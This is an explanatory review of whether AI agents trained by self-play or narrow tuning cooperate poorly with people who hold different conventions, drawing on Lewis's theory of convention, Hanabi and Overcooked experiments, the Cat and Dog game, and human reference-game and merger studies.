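# Do narrowly aligned AI agents cooperate badly with people whose conventions differ?

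## Conventions, narrow tuning and the question

A convention is a way of acting that members of a group follow because they expect one another to follow it, although another way would have worked as well. Examples include driving on the right in the United States, the meanings of words, and greeting people with a handshake or a bow. People learn many conventions and switch between them depending on whom they are with. An artificial intelligence (AI) agent, a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, also acquires conventions, usually in training and often from partners that are copies of itself. When such an agent meets a person with different conventions, the two may cooperate badly. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, what causes it, and whether the solution is to make agents more flexible or simply to choose better conventions for them.

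### Lewis's account of convention

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis starts from the coordination problem, in which two or more people each choose an action, the result depends on everyone's choices, and their interests mostly coincide. At least two combinations of actions must also be stable, meaning that if any one person departed from the combination, that person would do worse and nobody else would gain. On a two-lane road, everyone keeping left is one such combination and everyone keeping right is another. Drivers care little which one prevails, but a mixture is dangerous.

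A convention is a regularity that solves a problem of this kind when the problem keeps coming back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's conditions, which in plain words are these:

- Everyone in the population conforms to the regularity.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
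- Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do.
- There is a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer to see universal on the same proviso.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The rival regularity makes a convention arbitrary. Eating is not a convention, because people have no alternative to it.

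Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause, and two of the objections reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matter for artificial agents. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as the members of an isolated society might with their only language. An agent that has encountered only one way of doing things is in much the same position. Others hold that some conventions are less arbitrary than others, because some solutions are more likely to emerge. If they are right, some conventions are easier for a stranger to guess.

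Lewis argues that people coordinate through their expectations of one another. These expectations can come from explicit agreement or from one option standing out, which he calls salience. Most often they come from precedent, when people repeat what worked last time. For this to work, the people now facing the problem must know the precedent and expect each other to know it. A new human partner knows none of the many precedents an agent has built up by training with copies of itself.

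Some conventions are shared by only a few people. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, contrast the word "espresso", which an English speaker can use with any stranger in an American café, with the shorthand and private jokes of friends. Psychologists use the term conceptual pact for a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to refer to something.

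### The games and the terms of the tests

Much of the experimental work uses two cooperative games. One is Hanabi, a card game for two to five players in which everyone sees the other players' cards but not their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules. The deck holds 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. Discarding recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives whenever someone plays a card that does not fit. A team that loses all three lives scores zero; otherwise it scores a point per stacked card, up to 25.

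A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of every card it wants to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a partner who points out a green card. The card's colour is grounded information, which is true whoever gives the hint. If the two players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this", and a newcomer has no way of knowing that.

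Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version that researchers use. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and deliver it for a shared 20 points, repeating this until time runs out. The cooks don't give each other hints, and their conventions concern who does which job and who gives way in a narrow passage. In one case the paper describes, the best plan is for the person to load an onion while the agent delivers a finished soup, but the person goes for a plate instead. An agent that expects the best plan keeps walking towards its own plates, and nobody fetches the onion.

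Developers commonly train agents for such games by self-play, that is, with copies of themselves, and the self-play score is what a team of copies earns. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the trouble with this method. Where a game has interchangeable solutions, copies can settle on any of them and lose nothing, but a second training run may settle on another. Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents that were trained apart. For two agents A and B in a game with two roles, the cross-play score is the average over both seatings:

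cross-play(A, B) = ½ × [score with A first and B second + score with B first and A second]

An agent that scores high in self-play but low in cross-play owes much of its success to conventions that outsiders do not share. The usual cross-play test pairs runs of the same training method, and those runs may share conventions that other partners lack. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call success on this test necessary but not sufficient for cooperation with unseen partners.

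Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no prior agreement on the particular game. In the strict version defined by Hu and colleagues (2020), the agent has no time to adjust during play, and its partner is also an agent built for zero-shot coordination. Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader problem. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it by three assumptions: the teammates have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the agent cannot control how the others behave, and all of them share a common objective. The agent may study its teammates and adapt during play. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models that must work together through ordinary conversation. Pairing a person with an AI agent is closer to ad hoc teamwork than to strict zero-shot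 coordination, because people adjust as they play and have not been optimised for the encounter.

### Cat and Dog

A toy game from *Off-Belief Learning*, known in later work as Cat and Dog, shows the harm of guessing a partner's conventions wrongly. Alice sees a cat or a dog, which a barrier hides from Bob. She can signal to him for free by setting a light on or off, remove the barrier for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob sees either the light or the animal, and he can guess which animal it is or quit for a reward of 0.5. The pair gains 10 for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

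Two conventions solve the game perfectly. The light can mean "cat" when it is on and "dog" when it is off, or the reverse. Partners who share a convention earn 10 every time. If they hold opposite conventions and Bob trusts the light, he is wrong every time and they lose 10.

Let p be the probability that Bob gives the light the same meaning as Alice does. Signalling then earns, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

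Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5 whatever Bob believes about lights. Signalling is better only if 20p − 10 > 5, which means p > 0.75.

| Probability that the meaning is shared | Signalling earns | Revealing earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 5 |

With a complete stranger, p is about one half, and signalling is worse than even ending the game at once. Bob, however, should guess whenever he is more than 52.5 per cent sure what the light means, because the safe 5 is gone by the time he sees it. Protecting the pair therefore depends on Alice's decision whether to signal. Lewis had already made the general point that how confident a person needs to be before joining in a solution depends on the payoffs. In one of his examples, success gains 3 and a failed attempt loses 26, so the chooser needs to be more than 90 per cent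 sure.

Self-play removes this uncertainty from training. Once copies have settled on a code, the partner always shares it, p is 1, and the light is plainly the better choice. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents this way and then paired them with each other. About half the pairings earned 10 and the rest lost 10, for an average near zero. Agents trained by their own method, which keeps an agent from reading anything into a partner's past actions beyond the grounded facts, removed the barrier and earned 5 with everyone. (Language models from different developers, playing from a written description of the game, also fall well short of 5.)

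Caution can also lose points. If Alice and Bob share a code, Alice gives up 5 points a round by always removing the barrier. Whether an agent should rely on a convention depends on how many of its likely partners share it. For driving on the right in the United States, p is close to 1.

### Three senses of narrowness

Narrow tuning is training that rewards one mode of behaviour where several would do equally well. Self-play is narrow tuning in practice, because once the copies have settled on a code, no other code earns any reward. Language models can also be narrowly tuned in post-training, when developers use examples or rewards to shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, observe that this stage is meant to narrow behaviour to some extent, because developers want good behaviour to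 be reliable and bad behaviour to be rare.

Critics of narrow tuning have at least three different complaints, and it helps to keep them apart.

Default behaviour is what a model does when the prompt doesn't specify which perspective or convention to follow. Narrow tuning can make this default nearly uniform, so that Alice always lights the lamp for a cat. This is harmless in itself, and a partner may find it convenient.

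Suppose Alice lights a lamp to mean a cat, and Bob takes the light to mean a dog. They fail because their conventions differ. Alice would do well with a partner who took the light to mean a cat, but if she varied her code from round to round, she would do well with neither partner.

**An agent can lose the ability to leave its default.** In this case, Alice keeps using her own convention even after someone tells her that Bob reads the light the other way, or after she watches him guess wrong five times in a row. For language models, the corresponding term is steerability, which is how well a model follows a perspective or convention given in its context when that differs from its default.

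An agent is brittle in the strict sense only if it has lost the ability to be steered away from its default. Dierking and colleagues distinguish an agent's default behavior from its steerability and stress that either can narrow without the other. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan, and then stops. A narrow default does not harm this user, because the assistant adapts. To separate default from steerability, they ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with an instruction to answer from a stated point of view.

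Research on games has mostly been less careful with the word "brittle". Bard and colleagues call the learned Hanabi policies they tested "extremely brittle" because they were unreliable with unfamiliar teammates. In a one-round game like Cat and Dog, a low cross-play score shows only a mismatch, because the agent receives no information about its partner that it could use to adjust. Failure to adjust during a full game of Hanabi or Overcooked is better evidence of brittleness, because the agent can observe its partner's habits over many turns.

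### Four views and where they part

One view holds that narrow training makes brittle partners. Carroll and colleagues argue that agents trained with themselves converge on ways of working that people can't follow or use to make themselves understood. A second view holds that a fixed, predictable partner is good enough, or even better than a flexible one, because people can learn its ways and adapt to it. A third holds that narrow training is harmless if it instils conventions that people already share, such as the written Hanabi conventions that Chirra and colleagues gave their agents. A fourth holds that developers must train agents to adapt, for instance by exposing them to many conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) took this approach and tested the resulting agent in Overcooked with 25 people. Someone who accepts the first view as a diagnosis can still choose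 any of the other three as the remedy.

They disagree first about what causes the failures. If self-play causes them by teaching agents private codes, then different training partners or a shared code should fix them. But Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, find poor coordination among language models that had no self-play training on the games tested. They point to weak reasoning about the partner's beliefs and a failure to notice that no convention exists yet. A shared code would still help such agents where it applied, but not in new situations.

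Whether an agent must give up predictability to be adaptable is a separate and real dispute, as Cat and Dog shows. Suppose Alice and Bob use opposite codes, play many rounds, and see their score after each. If one switches and the other doesn't, they earn 10 a round from then on. If neither switches, they keep losing 10 a round. If both switch at once, they are still mismatched, and may keep switching without ever matching. An adaptable player therefore needs a partner who stays fixed, which favours the second view as long as the person is willing and able to adapt.

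The last disagreement is about evidence. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test agents with a human proxy, a program trained or written to play as people do. Carroll and colleagues tested agents with both a proxy and real people. Self-play agents did far worse with the proxy than agents trained on human data, and the gap was smaller with real people. The proxy may exaggerate a real effect, perhaps because people make allowances for an awkward partner and a program that imitates recorded moves does not. Chirra and colleagues are wary of simulated partners because a set of them can be varied and new to the agent without resembling anyone it will meet in use.

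## How people form conventions with strangers and change them

People often have to work with someone who does not share their conventions, and how they manage it gives a standard for judging an AI agent in the same position. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly with the reference game, in which one person describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out. In the repeated version, the same pictures reappear over many rounds, which gives the pair time to invent names for them.

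### How a description becomes a name

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) introduced the version of the matching task that many later researchers have copied. Two students sat at separate tables with a screen between them. They had identical sets of 12 cards, each showing a tangram, an abstract black figure built from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had to put a shuffled set into the same order only by talking with the director. After each round, the experimenters told the pair about any mistakes, shuffled both sets and began again. Eight pairs played six rounds each, in about 25 minutes.

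Tangrams have no standard names, so directors began with long descriptions. One director first described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". Directors used 41 words per figure on average in the first round and 8 in the sixth, including words about where the card went. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one over the same rounds. Krauss and Weinheimer had found the same shortening in 1964, when a description of an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand shrank to "martini".

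Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening as joint work. The director offers a description, and the pair move on only when both believe the matcher has understood it. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher replied with a doubtful "uh". The director added that the rabbit was asleep and seemed to have its head pointing down, and the matcher said okay. Sometimes the matcher supplies the words, as when a director hesitated over the last card and took up the matcher's suggestion of "chair". In the first round, pairs placed only 18% of figures using a single description and a simple acceptance. By the fifth round they placed 88% this way, because the director could reuse a description the matcher had already accepted.

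People shorten a description when they have evidence that their particular listener understands it. Practice at describing the pictures cannot explain the shortening. Hawkins and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment by Hupet and Chantraine in which people repeatedly described the same pictures for an imaginary partner who would read the descriptions later. The descriptions did not get shorter, and some grew longer. Speakers also keep their descriptions long when they learn that the listener is making mistakes.

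Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the game online with 83 pairs who typed to each other. Three quarters of matchers sent at least one message in the first round, often a question, and only 4% did in the last. Directors dropped whole phrases at a time after the matcher had chosen correctly. Different pairs settled on quite different names for the same figure and then kept them, so the names were both arbitrary and stable, as Lewis's account of convention requires. They were not wholly arbitrary, since a word that picked out one figure from the rest was more likely to survive. In a description of a guy like an ice skater with one leg up, "skater" has better prospects than "guy" or "leg". (Researchers have since run games of this kind between people and language models, with poorer results.)

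The online game also shows how much people depend on talking freely. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's laboratory study, where people could interrupt, ask questions and go back as often as they liked, they made errors on only 2% of placements over all six rounds. In the first round of the online game, matchers chose the wrong figure 23% of the time when they stayed silent and 20% when they wrote something. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because the online matchers had to commit to one figure at a time and could not correct an early mistake by elimination.

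### When the partner changes

A pair's private names are useless to a newcomer. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested whether directors would realise this. A director played six rounds with one matcher and then six more, with the same figures, with another. In eight of the groups the second matcher had spent the first half in a separate room on an unrelated task, and so knew nothing of the names. Directors in these groups used the following number of words per figure:

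| Partner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matcher | 40.7 | 19.1 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Newcomer | 30.4 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

When directors met the newcomer, they went from about 8 words per figure back to about 30, then gradually shortened their descriptions again. In the last round with the first matcher, they had introduced 83% of the figures as already known, with phrases like "the stair climber". They did this for under 10% of the figures with the newcomer, and mostly went back to phrases like "someone climbing stairs". Mistakes stayed rare, at 2.3% across the whole study.

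The newcomer slowed the pair down but did not make it less accurate. A round that had taken 48 seconds with the first matcher took 196 with the newcomer, and the time fell to 40 seconds only by the sixth round. Directors gained a little from experience, since their first descriptions were about ten words shorter with the newcomer than they had been with the first matcher. After that, the lengths were nearly the same with both matchers. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark looked for directors who taught the newcomer the names they already used, with something like "Let's call this one stair climber from now on", and found none.

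They also varied what the second matcher had witnessed, with eight groups in each condition. Some second matchers had sat silently beside the director throughout the first half, and directors began with about 15 words per figure for them. Others had watched and listened by video from the next room. Directors used about 23 words for them, despite knowing that they had the same information as matchers who sat beside the director. A third set had sat behind the director and heard everything without seeing the figures. Directors used about 46 words for them, more than for complete newcomers, so hearing a name without knowing which figure it referred to did not help.

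Directors made these adjustments from what they knew of the new partner's history, before the partner had a chance to show any confusion. Every director whose new partner had sat beside them used a definite phrase for the first figure. Alice has to make the same kind of judgement in Cat and Dog when she chooses between signalling with the light and removing the barrier.

### When a familiar partner breaks a pact

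Listeners also keep track of partners. In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, Metzing and Brennan (2003) had people handle objects as a speaker working for the experimenters named the objects. Over several mentions, the speaker settled on a name for one object, such as "the shiny cylinder", which established a conceptual pact with the listener. Then either the same speaker or a new one asked for the object by its old name or a different name, "the silver pipe".

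When the speaker used the old name for an object, listeners found it equally quickly whoever was speaking. When the speaker used a new name, listeners were slower to look at the object if the speaker was their original partner than if the speaker was a stranger. Listeners apparently expected a familiar partner to keep using the agreed name unless something had changed, whereas a stranger had made no agreement and could use any name that fit. If I have called an object the shiny cylinder all morning and now ask you for the silver pipe, you may wonder whether I mean a different object.

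Psychologists disagree about why the names a partner used earlier affect listeners. The listener may reason about what the two of them have agreed, or the partner's voice may simply remind the listener of the words that partner used before. In *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, Kronmüller and Barr (2015) reviewed ten experiments and concluded that shared knowledge accounts for only a minor part of the effect. In *Partner-specific adaptation in dialog*, Brennan and Hanna (2009) reanalysed the Metzing and Brennan experiment and found that the effect of the partner need not come late in processing. Some researchers had argued that listeners take their partner into account only then, as a correction.

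*Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts* cites research in which even three- and four-year-olds expected an adult to keep using earlier names, and this expectation depended on which adult was speaking. If simple memory is enough to produce this behaviour, an agent may be able to do the same by remembering who used which name, without an elaborate theory of its partner's mind.

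People can also keep using a pact after they no longer need it. In an experiment by Brennan and Clark that Hawkins and colleagues describe, speakers called an object "the shoe" while it was the only shoe in view. When other shoes appeared, they switched to "the pennyloafer". Many kept saying "the pennyloafer" after the other shoes were gone, although "the shoe" would have been enough. This does little harm to a partner who shares the pact, but it shows that people do not work out the best name afresh each time.

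### From one partner to a community

If people started from nothing with every new partner, no group would ever acquire a common language. Fay, Garrod and colleagues (2010) studied how names spread, using a drawing game similar to Pictionary. Each person in a community of eight played with the other seven in turn. After the first few changes of partner, people began afresh, much as the tangram directors did. With later partners, their opening drawings came closer and closer to the ones they had settled on before. By the end the community's signs worked as well as those of pairs who had stayed together throughout, and were just as economical. There were only four communities, so the result needed a larger test. (A group can also abandon a convention after it has spread, for example when a committed minority holds out for another.)

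Hawkins and colleagues built a model to explain why people start afresh at first and generalise later. They call it CHAI, for Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference. In this model a person holds a belief about what words mean to each partner, and also a belief about what they mean in the community as a whole. Each new partner starts out as a typical member of the community, and evidence about that partner then revises both beliefs. The central formula is

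P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

φₖ is the set of meanings that partner k gives to words, and Θ is the pattern of meanings across the community. Dₖ is the record of exchanges with partner k, including what the speaker meant and said and what the listener chose. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The right side multiplies how well a set of meanings explains this partner's behaviour, how common such meanings would be in a community of a given kind, and how plausible that kind of community was to begin with. The simulations also give older exchanges less weight, so that an early misunderstanding does not have a lasting effect.

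A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose Ana wants to use the word "climber" for one of two figures. She has no idea what share of people would take it to mean that figure, so she treats every share from none to all as equally likely. The chance that her partner Ben takes the word as she does is therefore 0.5. Suppose also that a listener picks the figure he thinks the word means nine times out of ten. Ana says "climber" and Ben picks the right figure. The chance that he shares her meaning is now

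(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Ana has learned much less about the next stranger. If Ben shares her meaning, the chance that the next person does too is 2/3, and if he doesn't, it is 1/3. She is now 90% sure that Ben shares it, so her estimate for the next person is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63.

| What Ana has seen | Chance that Ben shares her meaning | Chance that the next stranger does |
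|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ben is right once | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Ben is right twice | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Ben certainly shares it | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ben and one other person certainly share it | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ben and two others certainly share it | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Ben may be unusual, so however often he gets it right, Ana's confidence that a stranger shares the code cannot rise above 2/3 unless she plays with more partners. In Cat and Dog, relying on a code is worth the risk only when the chance that the partner shares it is above 0.75. Given the beliefs in the table, Ana should play safe with her second partner, could do either with her third, and should rely on the code with her fourth.

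The model also explains why first descriptions are long. In one of the simulations, the speaker has two words for a figure and is 55% sure that each will make the listener think of the right one. Using one word alone misleads the listener 45% of the time. If the speaker uses both, both words are right about 30% of the time and both are wrong about 20% of the time. In the other half of cases the words conflict, and the listener learns nothing. Hawkins and colleagues treat misleading the listener as much worse than telling the listener nothing, so the second word is worth the effort at first. Once the speaker is confident that either word will work alone, adding the other is no longer worth the effort.

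On this account, a good partner starts with words that most people in the community would understand, then adjusts them based on how the individual responds. With someone new, a good partner goes back to being explicit, because what the last partner understood is weak evidence of what the next one will understand. Going back to 30 words in the tangram game was the right response to not knowing what the newcomer knew.

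Hawkins and colleagues compared their model with two simpler ones. An agent with a single set of meanings for everyone carries its habits from one partner to the next. In the simulations, agreement within pairs of such agents fell from 99% to 85% when they changed partners. An agent that learns about each partner separately avoids this, but its group never settles on common names. Only agents with both levels of belief kept agreeing with their current partner while the group converged. An agent trained purely by self-play is likely to resemble the agent with one set of meanings, because it never needed to tell partners apart in training.

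The researchers then tested the predictions with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played a typed tangram game with the other three in turn, for 16 trials per partner, and coloured avatars showed when the partner had changed. Messages got shorter over the trials with each partner, then longer again when the partner changed. First messages also got shorter from one partner to the next, and the names used within a group grew more alike. None of the simpler models predicts all of this. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain part of it, since people may just get better at describing tangrams. Their best evidence against that explanation is that people converged on similar names within each group, but the names differed between groups.

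In another of their experiments, pairs had to give meanings to made-up words such as "niwa". Some pairs always had to tell very similar shapes apart, and others never did. The pairs developed specific words where fine differences mattered and more general ones where they did not. But with no common language to fall back on, 29 of the 127 pairs who finished were still below 75% accuracy in the last quarter of the 96 trials.

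### When two private codes merge

In the tangram game, the newcomer arrived without names for the figures. Coordinating is harder when both sides arrive with names of their own. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, studied this case as a small-scale model of a company merger. They gave pairs of students the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round one student, the manager, had to get the other, the employee, to pick out eight of the photographs in the right order. Both earned a dollar minus a deduction for the time they took. The pairs played 20 rounds and swapped roles after each one.

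The pairs' codes became very private. One pair first described a picture at length as two men and a woman looking at charts on a computer, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". One pair named a picture after a professor who had taught them both and who looked like a man in it.

Weber and Camerer then merged two pairs. One student from the pair taking over became the manager for ten more rounds, and described the pictures to two employees at once. One employee was the manager's old partner and the other came from the other pair. The fourth student dropped out. Over 11 such mergers, the average completion times were:

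| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 249 |
| Round 10 | 95 |
| Round 20, the last before the merger | 48 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| Average of rounds 1 to 5 after the merger | 111 |
| Average of rounds 6 to 10 after the merger | 61 |

Times rose in all 11 sessions. In the first merged round, the old partners took 114 seconds and the newcomers 146. The old partners slowed down because they had to sit through explanations they did not need. By the fourth round both were at about 80 seconds. Five groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs, so group size did not cause the slowdown. Further sessions in which one person was manager throughout gave the same results, so the fixed role of manager did not cause it either. The merged groups were still much faster than beginners and had nearly returned to their old speed by the last five rounds, which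 shows that people can merge two codes but need several rounds to do it.

Most students underestimated how long the merged groups would take, even though they had all just spent 20 rounds building a code from nothing. Before the merger, Weber and Camerer asked all the students to predict the average time over the ten merged rounds. The students had the complete record of both pairs' times, and each knew that whoever dropped out would earn up to $10 for an accurate guess. They predicted 69 seconds on average, but the true figure was 86. Of the 43 predictions, 33 were too low.

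When the merged rounds went badly, people tended to blame each other. Weber and Camerer asked them to rate their partners' ability at the task on a nine-point scale. Newcomers had given their old partner 6.7 on average and gave the new manager 4.8. The manager's old partner gave the manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2. Managers gave their old partner 6.4 and the newcomer 5.5, though with 11 managers that difference could easily be chance. Both members of the original pair rated the newcomer lower even though they agreed that the newcomer had the harder job. The same bias could affect trials of AI partners, where a user's low rating may partly reflect unfamiliar conventions rather than poor ability.

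One exchange shows how the trouble arose. The manager and an earlier partner had called a picture "coffee mugs", while the newcomer and her earlier partner had called it "cupboard in back". The newcomer found a picture with mugs, but other pictures had mugs too, so she asked whether there was a cupboard at the back. There was one, but the manager, annoyed by the delay, said they didn't know and told her to look for the mugs. The two spent nearly a minute on a picture that a "yes" would have settled, because the manager kept using the old pair's term after the newcomer had offered her own.

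Several features of the game may have made people less accommodating than the tangram directors were. The manager was under time pressure and had two listeners who knew different things, so a short name that one understood could confuse the other. The newcomer also had to unlearn a different code. A couple of participants asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began. A management consultant suggested starting the merged group on a new task for which neither side had names yet. Weber and Camerer proposed testing such remedies in later experiments.

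## The case that self-play makes agents brittle

Unlike the tangram directors, an agent trained by self-play has never had to start again with a new partner. Most of the evidence that this makes it a poor partner comes from games, where researchers can train many agents, pair them in new combinations and compare their scores.

### How copies settle on a code

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, describe a small game in which two players each choose a or b. Both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Always choosing a and always choosing b are equally good plans.

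Suppose two copies of an agent begin by choosing a about half the time. After each batch of practice, they multiply the frequency of each action by what it earned, then rescale so that the frequencies add up to 1. Let q be how often the copies choose a. Choosing a pays only when the partner does too, so it earns q on average, while b earns 1 − q. The new frequency of a is

q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

At exactly q = 0.5 nothing changes. But practice involves chance, and sooner or later one action gets slightly ahead. If a reaches 51%, the rule does the rest:

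| Batches of practice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

If a slips to 49%, the run ends at b by the same steps. Real learning algorithms are more complicated, but they have the same feedback. Each copy gains by matching whichever choice the other already makes slightly more often, and this strengthens the other's tendency to make that choice.

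By the end of training, the agents rarely encounter b. An agent that tries b scores 0 and learns to avoid it. Neither agent gets any reward for noticing that a partner prefers b, or for switching to b to match that partner. Two agents from separate runs match half the time, so the average cross-play score is 0.5, compared with 1 in self-play.

More options make this worse. In a game that Hu and colleagues devised, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match scores 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, and an agent from another run has a one in nine chance of matching it, so the pair averages 0.11. Strangers who both notice that only the tenth lever stands out can pull it and score 0.9 every time. But an agent trained to maximise its score with a copy of itself will never choose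 that lever, because the two can always score 1 on another.

Larger games have many more equivalent options. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, and there are 120 ways to relabel them. A code that gives each colour its own meaning therefore has 120 versions, all with the same self-play score.

### Why competitive games hide the problem

Self-play has produced agents that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker, although these agents also practised against themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result against any opponent. An opponent with unfamiliar habits can only do as well as the training partner or worse. MacQueen and Wright measure the risk from new partners as

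vulnerability = score with the training partner − worst score with any new partner.

An equilibrium strategy in a two-player contest of this kind has zero vulnerability. In the game with a and b, vulnerability is 1, the full payoff. A version of the guarantee holds in some games with more players, if they nearly break down into separate two-player contests and the players' strategies are also at or near equilibrium in each contest. MacQueen and Wright suggest this is why self-play does well at poker with several players.

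Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 because the person makes a poor choice. In the cooperative one, it plans for 8 but gets 1, the worst possible outcome, because the person doesn't do their half of the best plan.

### Overcooked with people

Carroll and colleagues tested this in five Overcooked kitchens. Two of their agents had practised only with other AI agents. One learned by plain self-play. The other belonged to a group of three that trained together, with copies of the best replacing the worst. To build a third agent, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a program to imitate half of this play. The third agent then practised with the imitator as its partner. (The other half of the recordings went into the human proxy used for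 testing.)

In most kitchens this third agent also began with self-play, then gradually switched to training with the imitator. Agents that trained with a competent imitator from the start tended to let it do all the work. Some self-play therefore helped agents learn to cook, as long as they later trained with the imitator.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some cases it and a person outscored two people playing together. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01). However, that result excluded 41 games in which the researchers judged that the person was not trying to cooperate, often because the person seemed to be testing when the agent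 would fail. With those games included, the advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The trial supports the claim that self-play produces worse partners for people, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

The failures were often easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, they stood waiting for a soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to travel in the same direction around the ring for a given part of the job, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the imitator used both pots. It kept to its own route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to adapt to the person's when fetching onions.

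Carroll and colleagues offer these observations as speculation, but another result supports them. In two of the kitchens, the imitator was a poor model of people, and practising with it helped less. Practice seems to have helped by giving the agent a more accurate expectation of its partner.

### Clashing habits or unfamiliar situations

Even when conventions don't clash, an agent can fail with a stranger who puts it in a situation it has never seen, such as a kitchen with plates left on several counters. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because their group-trained agents, which should have been more robust, also failed.

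Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested whether self-play agents do badly with new partners because they meet situations they didn't see in training, and found that this explains much of their difficulty. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more by a modified version. For the modified version, they let separately trained agents play together, saved every tenth situation that came up, and started practice games from those situations. The agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to agree on anything with the others.

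| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting points more than doubled the cross-play score in two kitchens and nearly closed the gap in a third. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked mostly tests how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations and is unsuitable for studying conventions. This conclusion is a little strong for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained. But the result changes how to read the earlier trial, where the agent that practised with a human imitator may have done better partly because the imitator was erratic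 and led it into more situations.

This finding still counts against self-play. An agent that fails because somebody has put a plate in an odd place is brittle in a more basic way than one that misreads a signal. But the finding does suggest an easier remedy, because broader training might fix the fault without any data from people.

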